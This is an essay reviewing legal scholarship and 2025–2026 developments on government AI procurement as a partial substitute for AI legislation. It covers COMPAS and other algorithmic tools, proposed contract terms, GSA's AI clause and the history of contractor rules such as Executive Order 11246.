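# Government Purchasing as a Substitute for AI Legislation: The Scholarship

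## Why does buying an AI system count as making policy?

Procurement is the process by which a government buys goods and services, from stating a need to managing the signed contract. Governments buy most of their AI from private companies. The U.S. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and some scholars have asked whether the terms of these purchases could partly substitute for one. Setting rules for companies through government contracts instead of statutes or regulations is known as regulation by contract.

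People who discuss the idea make three different claims. The first is that buying AI already makes policy, whether or not anyone intends it, because the design of the software settles questions that officials would otherwise have to settle. The second is that better contracts can govern the government's own use of AI. The third and most ambitious is that purchasing can set rules for the whole AI market, including private customers, in place of a statute. One can accept that purchases make policy today and still doubt that they could ever replace legislation. Coglianese and Lampmann have written mainly about the second claim, as has Rubenstein. The argument for the first claim is older and rests on how purchasing works.

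### How a government buys software, and who can object

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) uses New York City's six-step purchasing process as a model. First, an agency identifies a need and plans the purchase. It then writes and releases a solicitation, a public document describing what it wants and how it will judge offers. Companies compete. The agency selects a vendor and checks its background. The two sides negotiate and sign a contract, which several oversight offices must approve. Finally, the city comptroller registers the contract. Federal agencies instead follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that also supplies standard contract clauses.

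Purchasing rules exist to protect things like price, competition and fairness between bidders, so the right to complain belongs mostly to losing bidders. At the federal level, they can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. A person whom the software later scores or refuses generally has no standing to challenge the purchase.

The public usually doesn't get a say beforehand either. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions, normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. But it exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended ending the exemption. The Department of Agriculture voluntarily took public comments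 on such matters from 1971 until 2013.

The exemption still matters for AI. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the federal government, proposed a contract clause on AI. GSA took comments until March 20 through its process for routine updates to standing contracts, instead of using notice-and-comment rulemaking, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026).

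### What a vendor decides when it designs the software

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, give the fullest argument that purchases make policy. *Procurement as Policy* begins with *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a challenge to the use of COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a tool sold by the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again.

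One issue in the case was how the tool used gender, which Wisconsin's supreme court forbids judges to treat as a sentencing factor. The state said that it ran the same assessment on men and women, then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. No court that heard the case could establish how gender entered the analysis. In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question". He still urged the Court not to take the case, because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the Court declined it.

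Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign, in the court record or elsewhere, that Wisconsin had deliberated about gender when it bought COMPAS. A report to the state had stressed the need to test the tool on Wisconsin's own population, but the state used it on Loomis without doing so. On Mulligan and Bamberger's reading, the vendor decided a constitutional question, and the state bought the tool without knowing what the vendor had decided. A public-records study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman suggests that such ignorance was common.

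Mulligan and Bamberger then describe five kinds of design choice that embed policy. One is the choice of what a system optimizes, which rests on assumptions about how people behave. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served Muslim East African customers, relying on a program that searched food-stamp card transactions for signs of fraud. The signs were large purchases minutes apart, even-dollar totals, and households that made several unusually large purchases in one month. A newspaper reporter found ordinary explanations. Women shopped together in twos and threes, families without transport bought a lot at once (sometimes a whole goat for the freezer), and customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Choosing between one model of fraud for everybody and separate models for different populations is a policy decision. Mulligan and Bamberger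 do not say whether the department bought the program or wrote it, so the episode is better evidence that design makes policy than that purchasing does.

The target variable is what the system predicts, and it is often a stand-in. Nobody can observe every crime committed after release, so risk tools predict re-arrest instead. Police have historically watched communities of color more closely, so a tool trained on arrests partly predicts policing. An evaluation of COMPAS for California's prison department concluded that the tool reliably measured something that looked like recidivism risk, but found little evidence that it was recidivism risk.

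An agency that buys a predictive model also adopts the model's theory of why things happen. PredPol, a predictive policing product that dozens of US police departments adopted off the shelf, uses mathematics from seismology. It splits crime into background events and "aftershocks" that an earlier crime sets off. Earthquake aftershocks grow rarer with time and distance and spread outward from the source. Crimes need not follow this pattern, and people's willingness to report them varies in ways that have no parallel in geology.

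Training data can leave out people the system will be used to assess. The California evaluation found that the COMPAS data omitted eight groups of prisoners whose needs may have been greater, including people classified as mentally ill, and came largely from what offenders said about themselves. Decisions about data also include how to use information on race or gender, which Mulligan and Bamberger regard as undoubtedly a matter of policy.

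Their last category is how staff and software interact. Amazon's face-matching service Rekognition came with a default confidence threshold of 80 percent, although Amazon's documentation recommended at least 99 percent for many law enforcement uses. Using the default, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union found that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people in a database of arrestees, and the errors fell disproportionately on African-American and Latino members. Office rules matter as much as defaults. If a judge must justify on the record any departure from a risk score, doing so takes time and exposes the judge to blame if the person reoffends.

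An invented example shows how much one such setting can matter. Suppose a county buys a tool that scores 1,000 defendants from 1 to 10, and the vendor has set "high risk" at 7 and above. The tool flags 200 people, of whom 100 are later re-arrested. Another 150 people who score below 7 are also re-arrested. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would flag 120 more people, 40 of whom are re-arrested and 80 of whom are not, with no change to the data or the model. Choosing between the two cutoffs means judging whether flagging one more person correctly justifies flagging two more wrongly. Data cannot settle that judgment, and in this county the vendor made it by setting the default at 7.

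### Why an unexplained choice is open to challenge

Under the APA, a court sets aside an agency decision that is arbitrary and capricious, meaning it lacks a reasoned explanation. The agency must have examined the relevant data, and it must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It must rely on the reasons it had when it acted, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. An agency that simply used the cutoff that came with its software has no reasons to give. Mulligan and Bamberger call such complete abdication "an abject failure" under the standard.

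An agency cannot justify a choice just by explaining how the model works. Justification is harder with machine learning than with older government software, which applied rules that engineers had written down and critics could at least dispute. A machine learning model picks up patterns from the results of past decisions without the reasoning behind them. It also keeps its designers' assumptions after the agency's staff have changed their minds.

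They do not want this scrutiny for everything an agency buys. Software that guards a network or manages supplies is mostly a matter of internal management. They use two tests from older cases to identify the choices that do need reasoned decision-making. The first is whether the choice limits what officials can decide later. The second is whether it is a value judgment among several ways to carry out a law, rather than something the statute or technical knowledge determines.

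The cases fit the software surprisingly well. In *Pickus* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the parole board should have consulted the public before adopting a table that converted offense severity and a "salient factor score" into a range of months in prison. In *Community Nutrition Institute* (1987), the same court reached much the same conclusion about the Food and Drug Administration's numerical limits for contaminants in food. *Hoctor* (1996) concerned an internal memo that set eight feet as the height of "appropriate" fencing for dangerous animals. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the more exact a number is, the harder it is to claim that it was in the law all along. Courts have also sent decisions back because an agency weighed only one kind of error or did not disclose the method behind a risk model.

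Still, this is an argument by analogy. In those cases the agency wrote the table or the number itself rather than buying it under a contract, where the statutory exemption expressly applies. The article discusses a second gap only briefly. The APA binds federal agencies, while COMPAS in Wisconsin and PredPol in city police departments are state and local matters. The reasoning may carry over to state administrative law, but a defendant in Loomis's position could not simply invoke the federal cases.

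### From a procurement mindset to a policymaking one

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger object that purchasing has become a way to get around public law. Despite the title, they do not propose it as a substitute for statutes. They want agencies to replace a "procurement mindset", which treats software as equipment for a task that someone has already defined, with a policymaking mindset that brings in experts and the public.

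Their first remedy is shared expertise, since most agencies cannot assess a model on their own. They suggest that teams like the US Digital Service and 18F, which the Obama administration staffed with technologists to help other agencies, write common questions and guidance and lend out staff. Experience with the two teams was mixed. *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), which Bamberger co-signed, reported that the teams' work overlapped considerably and that they risked giving agencies conflicting advice.

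Algorithmic impact assessments are published reviews of an automated system's likely effects, done before an agency adopts it. Their precedent is environmental law, which requires agencies to study a project's consequences before approving it. An assessment makes the agency identify its choices and explain them in public, but does not forbid any of them. Mulligan and Bamberger insist that it works only if experts carry it out and the public can read it.

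Their most distinctive remedy is "contestable design", software that shows its value-laden settings to the people who use it and lets them question and adjust those settings as they work. A police department using Rekognition would see the confidence threshold on the screen and have to choose it. The design should also keep staff alert to errors they would otherwise miss. Radiologists who use detection software, for instance, check the films it marks as suspicious and catch many of its false alarms, but they seldom look again at films it marks as normal, so they miss nearly all the cancers it misses. Occasionally handing some of the task back to a person reduces this kind of complacency, as does showing how confident the system is.

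All of this assumes that the agency has some influence over how the software works. An agency that buys off-the-shelf software has little, and federal policy pushes agencies toward buying it. Cohen and colleagues explain that statutes dating back to 1979 favor private suppliers, and that White House guidance lets agencies build their own products only for "inherently governmental" functions.

### The AI Now Institute's assessments

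In 2018, Reisman and colleagues had already drawn up a procedure for impact assessments for the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI. The procedure starts before an agency signs a contract for a system, while it can still refuse.

The agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", which should cover software that assigns children to schools but not a spell-checker. It then discloses each system it has or plans to get, with the system's purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable. Next, it does its own assessment of possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and says how it will address them. It also explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months, and then the public comments. Anyone who thinks the agency has concealed a system or assessed it badly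 can go to an oversight body, or to court if the agency will not fix the problem. The agency repeats the process on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with a lighter update where little has changed.

Vendors' trade secrets are the obvious obstacle. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a system have real commercial value, but doubt that this applies to the system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They argue that the contract should at least make the vendor waive secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. The agency should settle this before signing, and a vendor's refusal to allow outside review is itself useful information. They also expect vendors to compete on openness once agencies demand it. This is an early hint of market spillover, in which a government purchasing requirement changes what companies sell to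 private buyers, though the report only predicts this competition, and only in the market for government technology.

Agencies acquire some systems without buying them. The data company Palantir gave its analysis platform to the New Orleans police for free. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* explains that because no money changed hands, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, including debate and approval by the city council, and key officials did not know about it. After reporters exposed the arrangement in 2018, the city let the agreement lapse. Seattle's police got a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and police foundations have paid for surveillance technology in New York and Los Angeles. Reisman and colleagues therefore want every system assessed before use, however the agency acquired it. This rule is sensible, but it governs use, so purchasing law alone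 could not establish it. The proposal also relies on legislation for other things, notably to fund outside audits, which could otherwise burden researchers and communities.

The AI Now Institute returned to the subject when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, asked in December 2023 for comments on its draft AI guidance. The institute called procurement a key lever for making public AI accountable. It worried that the draft encouraged hasty adoption and would let agencies use waivers to escape their obligations, and it asked for safeguards to stop waivers of risk assessment from becoming routine.

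The AI Now Institute was also concerned about market concentration. A government that tells every agency to adopt AI may make them all dependent on the same few dominant firms, which then become shared points of failure. The institute wanted vendors to charge nothing, or no more than cost, when an agency moves its data elsewhere, and to let other companies' services connect on equal terms. It also wanted a measure of how much agencies across government already depend on particular firms. This concern is in some tension with the hope that purchasing can discipline the industry, since an agency that cannot leave its supplier has little power to set conditions.

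### When the buying rules block the explanation

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy and research group, update the legal argument to 2026 in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment. They describe SweetREX, an AI tool named after the undergraduate who made it. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used it to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify themselves in writing. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government probably does not fully know how the underlying model was trained.

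That ignorance matters in rulemaking because an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A language model trained on internet forums may have learned prejudices that no official could lawfully consider. Goodwin and Salem argue that agencies and courts need, at the very least, information about the training to judge this risk.

Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency using AI in rulemaking generally cannot buy the underlying model under FAR Part 12, the rules for buying commercial products, and also comply with the APA. Part 12 grew out of a 1994 statute meant to make government buy more like a business. Agencies must research the market and buy a suitable commercial product if there is one, largely on the terms other customers get. Those terms do not include training data, model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) or audit logs. The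 agency can ask for them, but the vendor can refuse.

They think recent fixes fail for the same reason. OMB issued memos on buying AI under both President Biden and President Trump, but the memos instruct agencies and bind a contractor only once an agency writes them into a contract. GSA's proposed clause would bind contractors directly, and the technology industry objected at once. GSA asked for comments again in June 2026, in a notice that the trade group ACT (2026) cites. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) show that by August the clause's title covered only large language models.

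The claim that Part 12 and the APA cannot both be satisfied seems too strong. A court reviews the reasons an agency gives, so a repeal might survive review if the agency worked out its own case for it, even if a chatbot first suggested it. SweetREX looks so weak on this point because the office's rule was to ask staff for reasons only when they disagreed. Training records would not fix that, but they would help more where the model's output is itself the decision, as with a risk score.

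For AI that supports decisions under the APA, Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies return to FAR Part 15, the slower process of negotiated purchasing that Part 12 was meant to avoid. Part 15 gives agencies the most room to negotiate terms on training information and audits, though a vendor could still refuse those terms or decline to bid. Goodwin and Salem accept the delay because agencies would be using such a new technology in consequential decisions. They suggest that OMB and GSA streamline Part 15 for basic AI items in routine use, where months of waiting would help nobody, rather than start from Part 12.

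## How can contract terms act like AI regulation?

Goodwin and Salem's difficulty was that vendors can refuse an agency's requests for information. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Erik Lampmann, a practicing lawyer, are more hopeful about what an agency can get by asking. They turned to contracts partly because they worry that legislatures will restrict government AI too bluntly. A 2017 New York City bill, for example, would have made vendors publish the source code of every algorithm they built for the city. Companies objected, policy experts warned that people could use the code to game the benefits system, and the mayor's office predicted that vendors would stop working with the city, so the city settled for a task force.

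Some scholars argue that contracts have three advantages over legislation. First, agencies can start immediately, because a procurement officer can add a term on bias testing without a new law. Second, agencies can fit the terms to each use and try different ones in the next contract, whereas a statute has to cover many agencies at once. Third, the terms can spread norms through the industry, because a vendor that changes its practices for the government may find it easier to do the same for all its clients.

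Coglianese and Lampmann tentatively suggest that norms set through government AI contracts could spread to the wider market. Their evidence comes from California cities that required their own buildings to meet LEED, a voluntary energy-efficiency standard. In those cities, a larger share of private construction companies also met the standard, and compliance reportedly rose in neighboring towns. But LEED was a ready-made standard that private builders could adopt, whereas for AI, Coglianese and Lampmann cite a count of more than 150 sets of voluntary principles.

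They also wrote mainly about software that a vendor builds for one agency, whereas the federal rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern general-purpose language models. An agency has less influence over a product that millions of other people use, but if it does get the product changed, private customers are more likely to get the change too.

### What Coglianese and Lampmann want in the contract

Trade secrets take up the most space in their article. A Houston school district used a private firm's algorithm to score teachers and relied on the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. When the teachers' union sued, the district could not explain the scores because the firm treated the algorithm as a trade secret. A federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to a jury. In *Loomis*, by contrast, Wisconsin's supreme court accepted very limited disclosure. An agency can't predict whether a court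 will accept limited disclosure, so it should get the information when it signs the contract.

Coglianese and Lampmann think vendors should have to show what goal the algorithm serves, that tests confirm it serves that goal, and that the agency is using it as intended. None of this requires the source code. People affected by the system should also be able to check their own data for errors, and a judge could examine any real secrets in private. The contracts Brauneis and Goodman collected suggest this is realistic, since agencies did not always give in to vendors' demands for secrecy. Requiring vendors to mark each passage they considered secret often reduced excessive claims.

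On privacy and security, the contract would require reasonable safeguards, prompt notice of a breach and a right for the agency to inspect source code after an intrusion. The vendor could not keep personal data for its own business, even after removing names, or use the software to predict private characteristics that the task doesn't require. The paper's example is a company that worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant and sent them advertisements for maternity products.

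Coglianese and Lampmann's third subject is impact statements and audits. They would have the vendor write a statement setting out the system's purpose, the problems it might cause and a plan for avoiding them, whereas the AI Now Institute's procedure has the agency assess the system. Auditors would check the vendor's work against the statement once or twice a year. Coglianese and Lampmann concede that vendors may comply only superficially, and that auditors paid by the vendor have reasons to be lenient.

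Finally, the contract should require the vendor to take part in public consultation. When Boston used an algorithm to redesign its school bus schedules, the new schedules did not reflect parents' priorities and drew a backlash from them. Listening sessions beforehand might have revealed the problem, but the people who built the schedules would have needed to attend. Such a term would restore some of the public comment that purchasing law leaves out, but only where the agency chooses to include it.

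### Making vendors compete on risk

In *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*, Washburn University law professor Rubenstein proposes that agencies take AI risk into account when choosing vendors. The piece summarizes his longer article, *Acquiring Ethical AI*. Before buying, an agency would prepare a risk assessment covering transparency, accountability, privacy, security and bias, and it would update the assessment during the purchase. In the solicitation, it would ask vendors how they handle each risk, so that it could compare their answers and consider them in its decision. Vendors who expected this would compete for "an ethical edge", and two start-ups with different strengths might combine their offers.

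This works only if the agency has several offers to choose from and can tell a real safeguard from a well-written answer. Rubenstein gives reasons to doubt the second condition. He points out that decades of hiring limits have left the government dependent on contractors for technical work, and that it has too few experts of its own in some areas, including AI.

He claims less market spillover than Coglianese and Lampmann do. He expects the government's purchasing power and example to encourage innovation and public trust in AI, but does not predict that private customers will get the government's terms. He thinks the problems of government AI cannot be solved without procurement law, but he does not think procurement law is enough by itself. He also suggests that federal lawmakers require agencies to weigh AI risks, so part of his plan would need a change in the law.

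### How a preference becomes a requirement

A term in a government contract binds only the company that signs it. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, describes three ways such terms have effects beyond that company.

Congress can write a purchasing requirement into a statute, as it did in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which makes agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. A president can set purchasing policy by executive order, using powers such as those in the Procurement Act of 1949. Officials then turn the order into contract terms through OMB memos, changes to the FAR, and deviations, which depart from the standard rules for a whole class of contracts. An agency buying AI can also act informally, without a general rule, by favoring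 companies that follow a certain practice. Its main contractor can demand the same practice from suppliers.

An agency can write a preference into a purchase as a minimum condition, which a company must meet to be eligible, or as a scoring advantage, which only improves its chances. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because it changes behavior before anyone has announced a mandate. Suppose an agency scores offers out of 100 and reserves 10 points for companies that have put their models through a government test. A company that skips the test can still win, but only if it beats rivals that took it by more than 10 points on everything else. Few companies will want to give up 10 points, so most will take the test. The agency can then require the test in its next solicitation and lose hardly any bidders.

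Flow-down terms, which the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors and suppliers, reach companies that never deal with the government. Even without such a term, the main contractor has a strong reason to pass its duties on, because it certifies to the government that it has complied. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false certification can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and whistleblowers can bring these cases. A company that sells an agency a document tool built on someone else's model will therefore want written promises from the model's developer.

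As Tillipman has pointed out elsewhere, a small software company has little power over a large AI developer. It may therefore be unable to get the terms it needs from the developer, and flow-down can leave the liability with the firm least able to control the model.

### The voluntary testing of frontier models

Tillipman applies this to an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark. The order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing. An earlier version allowed 90 days of access, and the White House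 canceled its signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after technology leaders phoned to object.

OpenAI said within days that it would comply, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman attributes this partly to procurement. The leading developers already sell to the government and want to sell more, and they had just seen a contract dispute lead to a government-wide order to stop using Anthropic's technology. She says they also agreed because they will help write the framework's terms and because cooperating is their best argument against a compulsory framework. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how much of the pressure came from purchasing.

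Her prediction about agencies is easier to believe. Few agencies can judge a model's hacking abilities, so they will rely on any central test available. In March the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI, and in May it reported that it had completed more than 40 model assessments. A procurement officer who fears choosing the model behind the next cyberattack will prefer one that has been through the government's process. The "covered" label marks a model as risky rather than approved, but the developer can still point to its participation in the process.

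Tillipman mainly objects to the secrecy. A losing bidder could protest the visible terms of a solicitation but probably couldn't challenge the classified benchmark behind them. She proposes that the Commerce Department's center publish a common method and accredit outside testers, with the classified threat details in a confidential annex. When she wrote, the framework did not yet exist (the order set a deadline of August 1), and she cited no solicitation that rewarded companies for joining it. So far, the order only illustrates how a voluntary program could become a requirement.

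### From "woke AI" to a contract clause

The rules on "woke AI" began as an executive order and are now a contract clause in force. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, and the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

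The order addressed agencies, so it placed no new duty on vendors at this stage, but it did settle what agencies' contracts would have to contain. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's critical summary, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists the terms. Vendors must comply with the principles. If they fail to fix a violation in a reasonable time and lose the contract, they must pay the costs of taking the model out of service. They must also disclose material such as system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and evaluations, but not the model's weights.

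OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), sent agencies their instructions on December 11 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article on OMB's earlier AI memos, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that an agency can follow. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies (Mondaq, *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). A company seeking a contract now had to measure its model's political bias and disclose the result (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 (Digital Policy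 Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

The Energy Department turned the principles into a contractual duty. Its contracting officers must insert a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", and a vendor that breaks it may lose the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. Tillipman reports that the department treats compliance as "material" to winning the award and getting paid. A false statement leads to liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material.

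### What GSA first proposed

GSA's draft of March 2026 went much further. Clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered every kind of AI and overrode any conflicting vendor terms. The vendor had to make "commercial efforts" to keep its system truthful and nonpartisan, and the system could not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA could test for this at any time with benchmarks it did not have to disclose.

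Most of the draft's terms were unrelated to ideology. The draft barred vendors from training models on government data or using the data in their own business decisions, and it required them to delete the data when the contract ended. Vendors had to use only American AI, disclose every AI system within 30 days of the award and report security incidents within 72 hours. Before replacing a major version of a model, they had to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days to try the successor. The draft also prohibited their systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

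Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, supports a good part of this, including limits on the use of data, testing rights, incident reports, notice of changes and the ability to move to another supplier. She is particularly concerned about what she calls "data dust", the trail that officials leave when they use a system. A vendor could learn what an agency is working on and what it may want to buy next from the prompts officials write and the answers they reject.

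Tillipman thought the draft overreached where it went from protecting the buyer to controlling the product, most clearly in its ban on refusals. Vendors often make a model decline medical or legal questions because its answers are unreliable, so removing those refusals could make it harder to meet the clause's own demand for truthful output. The draft also made the main contractor responsible for every company behind the AI system, including those it had no subcontract with. It claimed ownership of things like feedback and improvements where limits on use would have been enough. She also saw an obvious problem in letting the government that wrote an order against "woke AI" judge neutrality with secret tests.

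She acknowledges the best defense of the draft, that most agencies lack the skill to negotiate such terms one by one and need a strong default, but she would rather build that skill. The lack of skill is also a problem for Coglianese and Lampmann, whose second advantage was terms fitted to each use. Agencies that cannot tailor a contract will use the standard clause, which may fit a particular use no better than a statute would.

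### The clause now in force

GSA narrowed the clause to language models in June. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, called the new draft "a dramatic improvement" but found that it still did not define "government usage context", the phrase on which much of the data protection depended. She proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether many such records together would reveal this. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections.

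GSA issued the final text at the end of September, with a definition close to Tillipman's. The text took effect on October 19 as a deviation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that it will remain GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). In late November it was still a deviation, and the rulemaking had not yet happened.

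| | March 2026 draft | Clause in force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any AI capability the government buys | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Political content | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system neutral and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
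| Suppliers | Main contractor answers for every provider of the AI system | Terms flow down to certain subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing the model | Reasonable costs after termination for violating the principles | At most 25 percent of the order after termination for cause |

Almost fifteen months passed between the executive order and GSA's binding clause. That is quick by Congress's standards but much slower than the immediate start Coglianese and Lampmann had in mind. By then, most of the order's central idea, the neutrality requirement, had been removed. Tillipman responded to the removal with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

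GSA's softened clause still requires vendors to supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, though it no longer lists them, and GSA can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an official could still use the wording to pressure a vendor, but that the shorter clause left less room to do so. The executive order also remains in force, so a company selling one model to several agencies may have to meet both GSA's clause and a stricter one like the Energy Department's.

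The method itself favors no particular policy. California's Executive Order N-5-26 also works through government purchasing, for different ends.

Coglianese and Lampmann expected vendors to extend government terms to their other clients. The useful parts of GSA's clause could instead spread through private buyers, and there is an early sign of this. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, urges private buyers to copy the clause's terms on model changes, which would give them notice, access to the new model and a chance to run their own tests. He warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. So far this is one writer's advice, and it concerns a protection that any customer would want. Private buyers have much less reason to copy terms that protect the public rather than themselves.

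## What do the older contractor rules show?

Presidents have used government contracts to set policy for private employers since 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt barred discrimination by defense contractors. Current hopes for AI contracts can be checked against that record. Two rules come up often in the writing on AI purchasing. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, required federal contractors to work against discrimination in their own hiring. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act sets accessibility requirements for government technology.

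### What Executive Order 11246 required

Executive Order 11246 required agencies to put certain duties into their contracts, and contractors had to pass them on to their subcontractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246* (2025), contractors could not discriminate by race, color, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or national origin (later amendments added some of these categories). They also had to open their records to the Labor Department and take "affirmative action" to ensure equal treatment.

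Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace every year. The plan compared the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified people the company could reasonably recruit. Where the company fell short, it set goals and a timetable. The Labor Department forbade quotas and judged companies on whether they had made a good-faith effort. The requirement applied even to workplaces that did no government work. GSA's AI clause is much narrower because it covers only the products the government buys.

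Enforcement was limited. Even in 2004, a busy year, the Labor Department's contract compliance office reviewed only about 1 percent of covered workplaces, according to Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*. It collected $34.5 million in settlements that year for more than 9,000 workers. Up to 2001, the government had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts, out of an estimated 500,000 or more that had held contracts since 1972, and it later reinstated about 60 percent of those 43. In 2024, near the end of the program, the office recovered $12.1 million, according to Mondaq's *LBJ's Executive Order 11246 Revoked*.

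For decades nobody seriously contested the President's power to impose such terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (2012) identifies *Contractors Association of Eastern Pennsylvania* (1971) as the first direct challenge to the antidiscrimination orders. Builders objected to a plan, issued under one of these orders, that required bidders on federally funded construction in Philadelphia to set minority hiring goals. The Third Circuit upheld the plan, reasoning that the government has an interest in drawing workers for its projects from the largest possible pool. Courts have since traced the order's authority to the Procurement Act, and some have added that Congress implicitly approved it.

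In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), however, the Fourth Circuit refused to apply the order to insurers that sold workers' compensation policies to contractors but had no government contracts. The court found too weak a connection between discrimination at an insurance company and what the government paid for its purchases. The ruling matters for flow-down in AI because a model's developer may be several companies removed from the agency using it.

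### Whether it changed who got hired

The studies disagree about the size of the effect, partly because they cover different years. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, Kurtulus (2015) used employers' reports to the government on more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003. She compared the makeup of each firm's workforce in years with and without federal contracts, allowing for trends in its industry and region. Becoming a contractor raised the share of Black women by an average of 0.041 percentage points and that of Black men by 0.040, which together come to about eight more Black employees in a firm of 10,000. Native American workers also gained, while Hispanic and Asian workers did not, and the share of white women fell slightly.

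Miller thinks comparisons of this kind understate the effect, because some companies without a contract used to have one, and the rule may have permanently changed how they hire. He instead followed workplaces before and after they first became subject to the rule, using data from 1978 to 2004. Before the first contract, the Black share of their employees did not change relative to workplaces that never had one. Five years after the first contract, the share had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 14 percent.

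The share also kept rising after the contracts ended, by another 0.8 points over the next five years. Miller suggests that the rule had pushed employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests and ties with employment agencies, which were worth keeping once they existed. He can't rule out other explanations, for example that employers revised their beliefs about Black workers.

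Later data are much less encouraging. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, linked workers' employment records in 19 states to federal contract data for 2000 to 2014. They found no significant effect on the share of minority workers or on hiring. The 95 percent confidence interval for their largest estimate excluded any rise in the minority share above 0.65 percent, which would take a share of 20 percent to about 20.1 percent. Neither contracts above the $50,000 threshold for written plans nor audits had a detectable effect. The paper is a draft, and the Census Bureau had not yet cleared some of its estimates for release.

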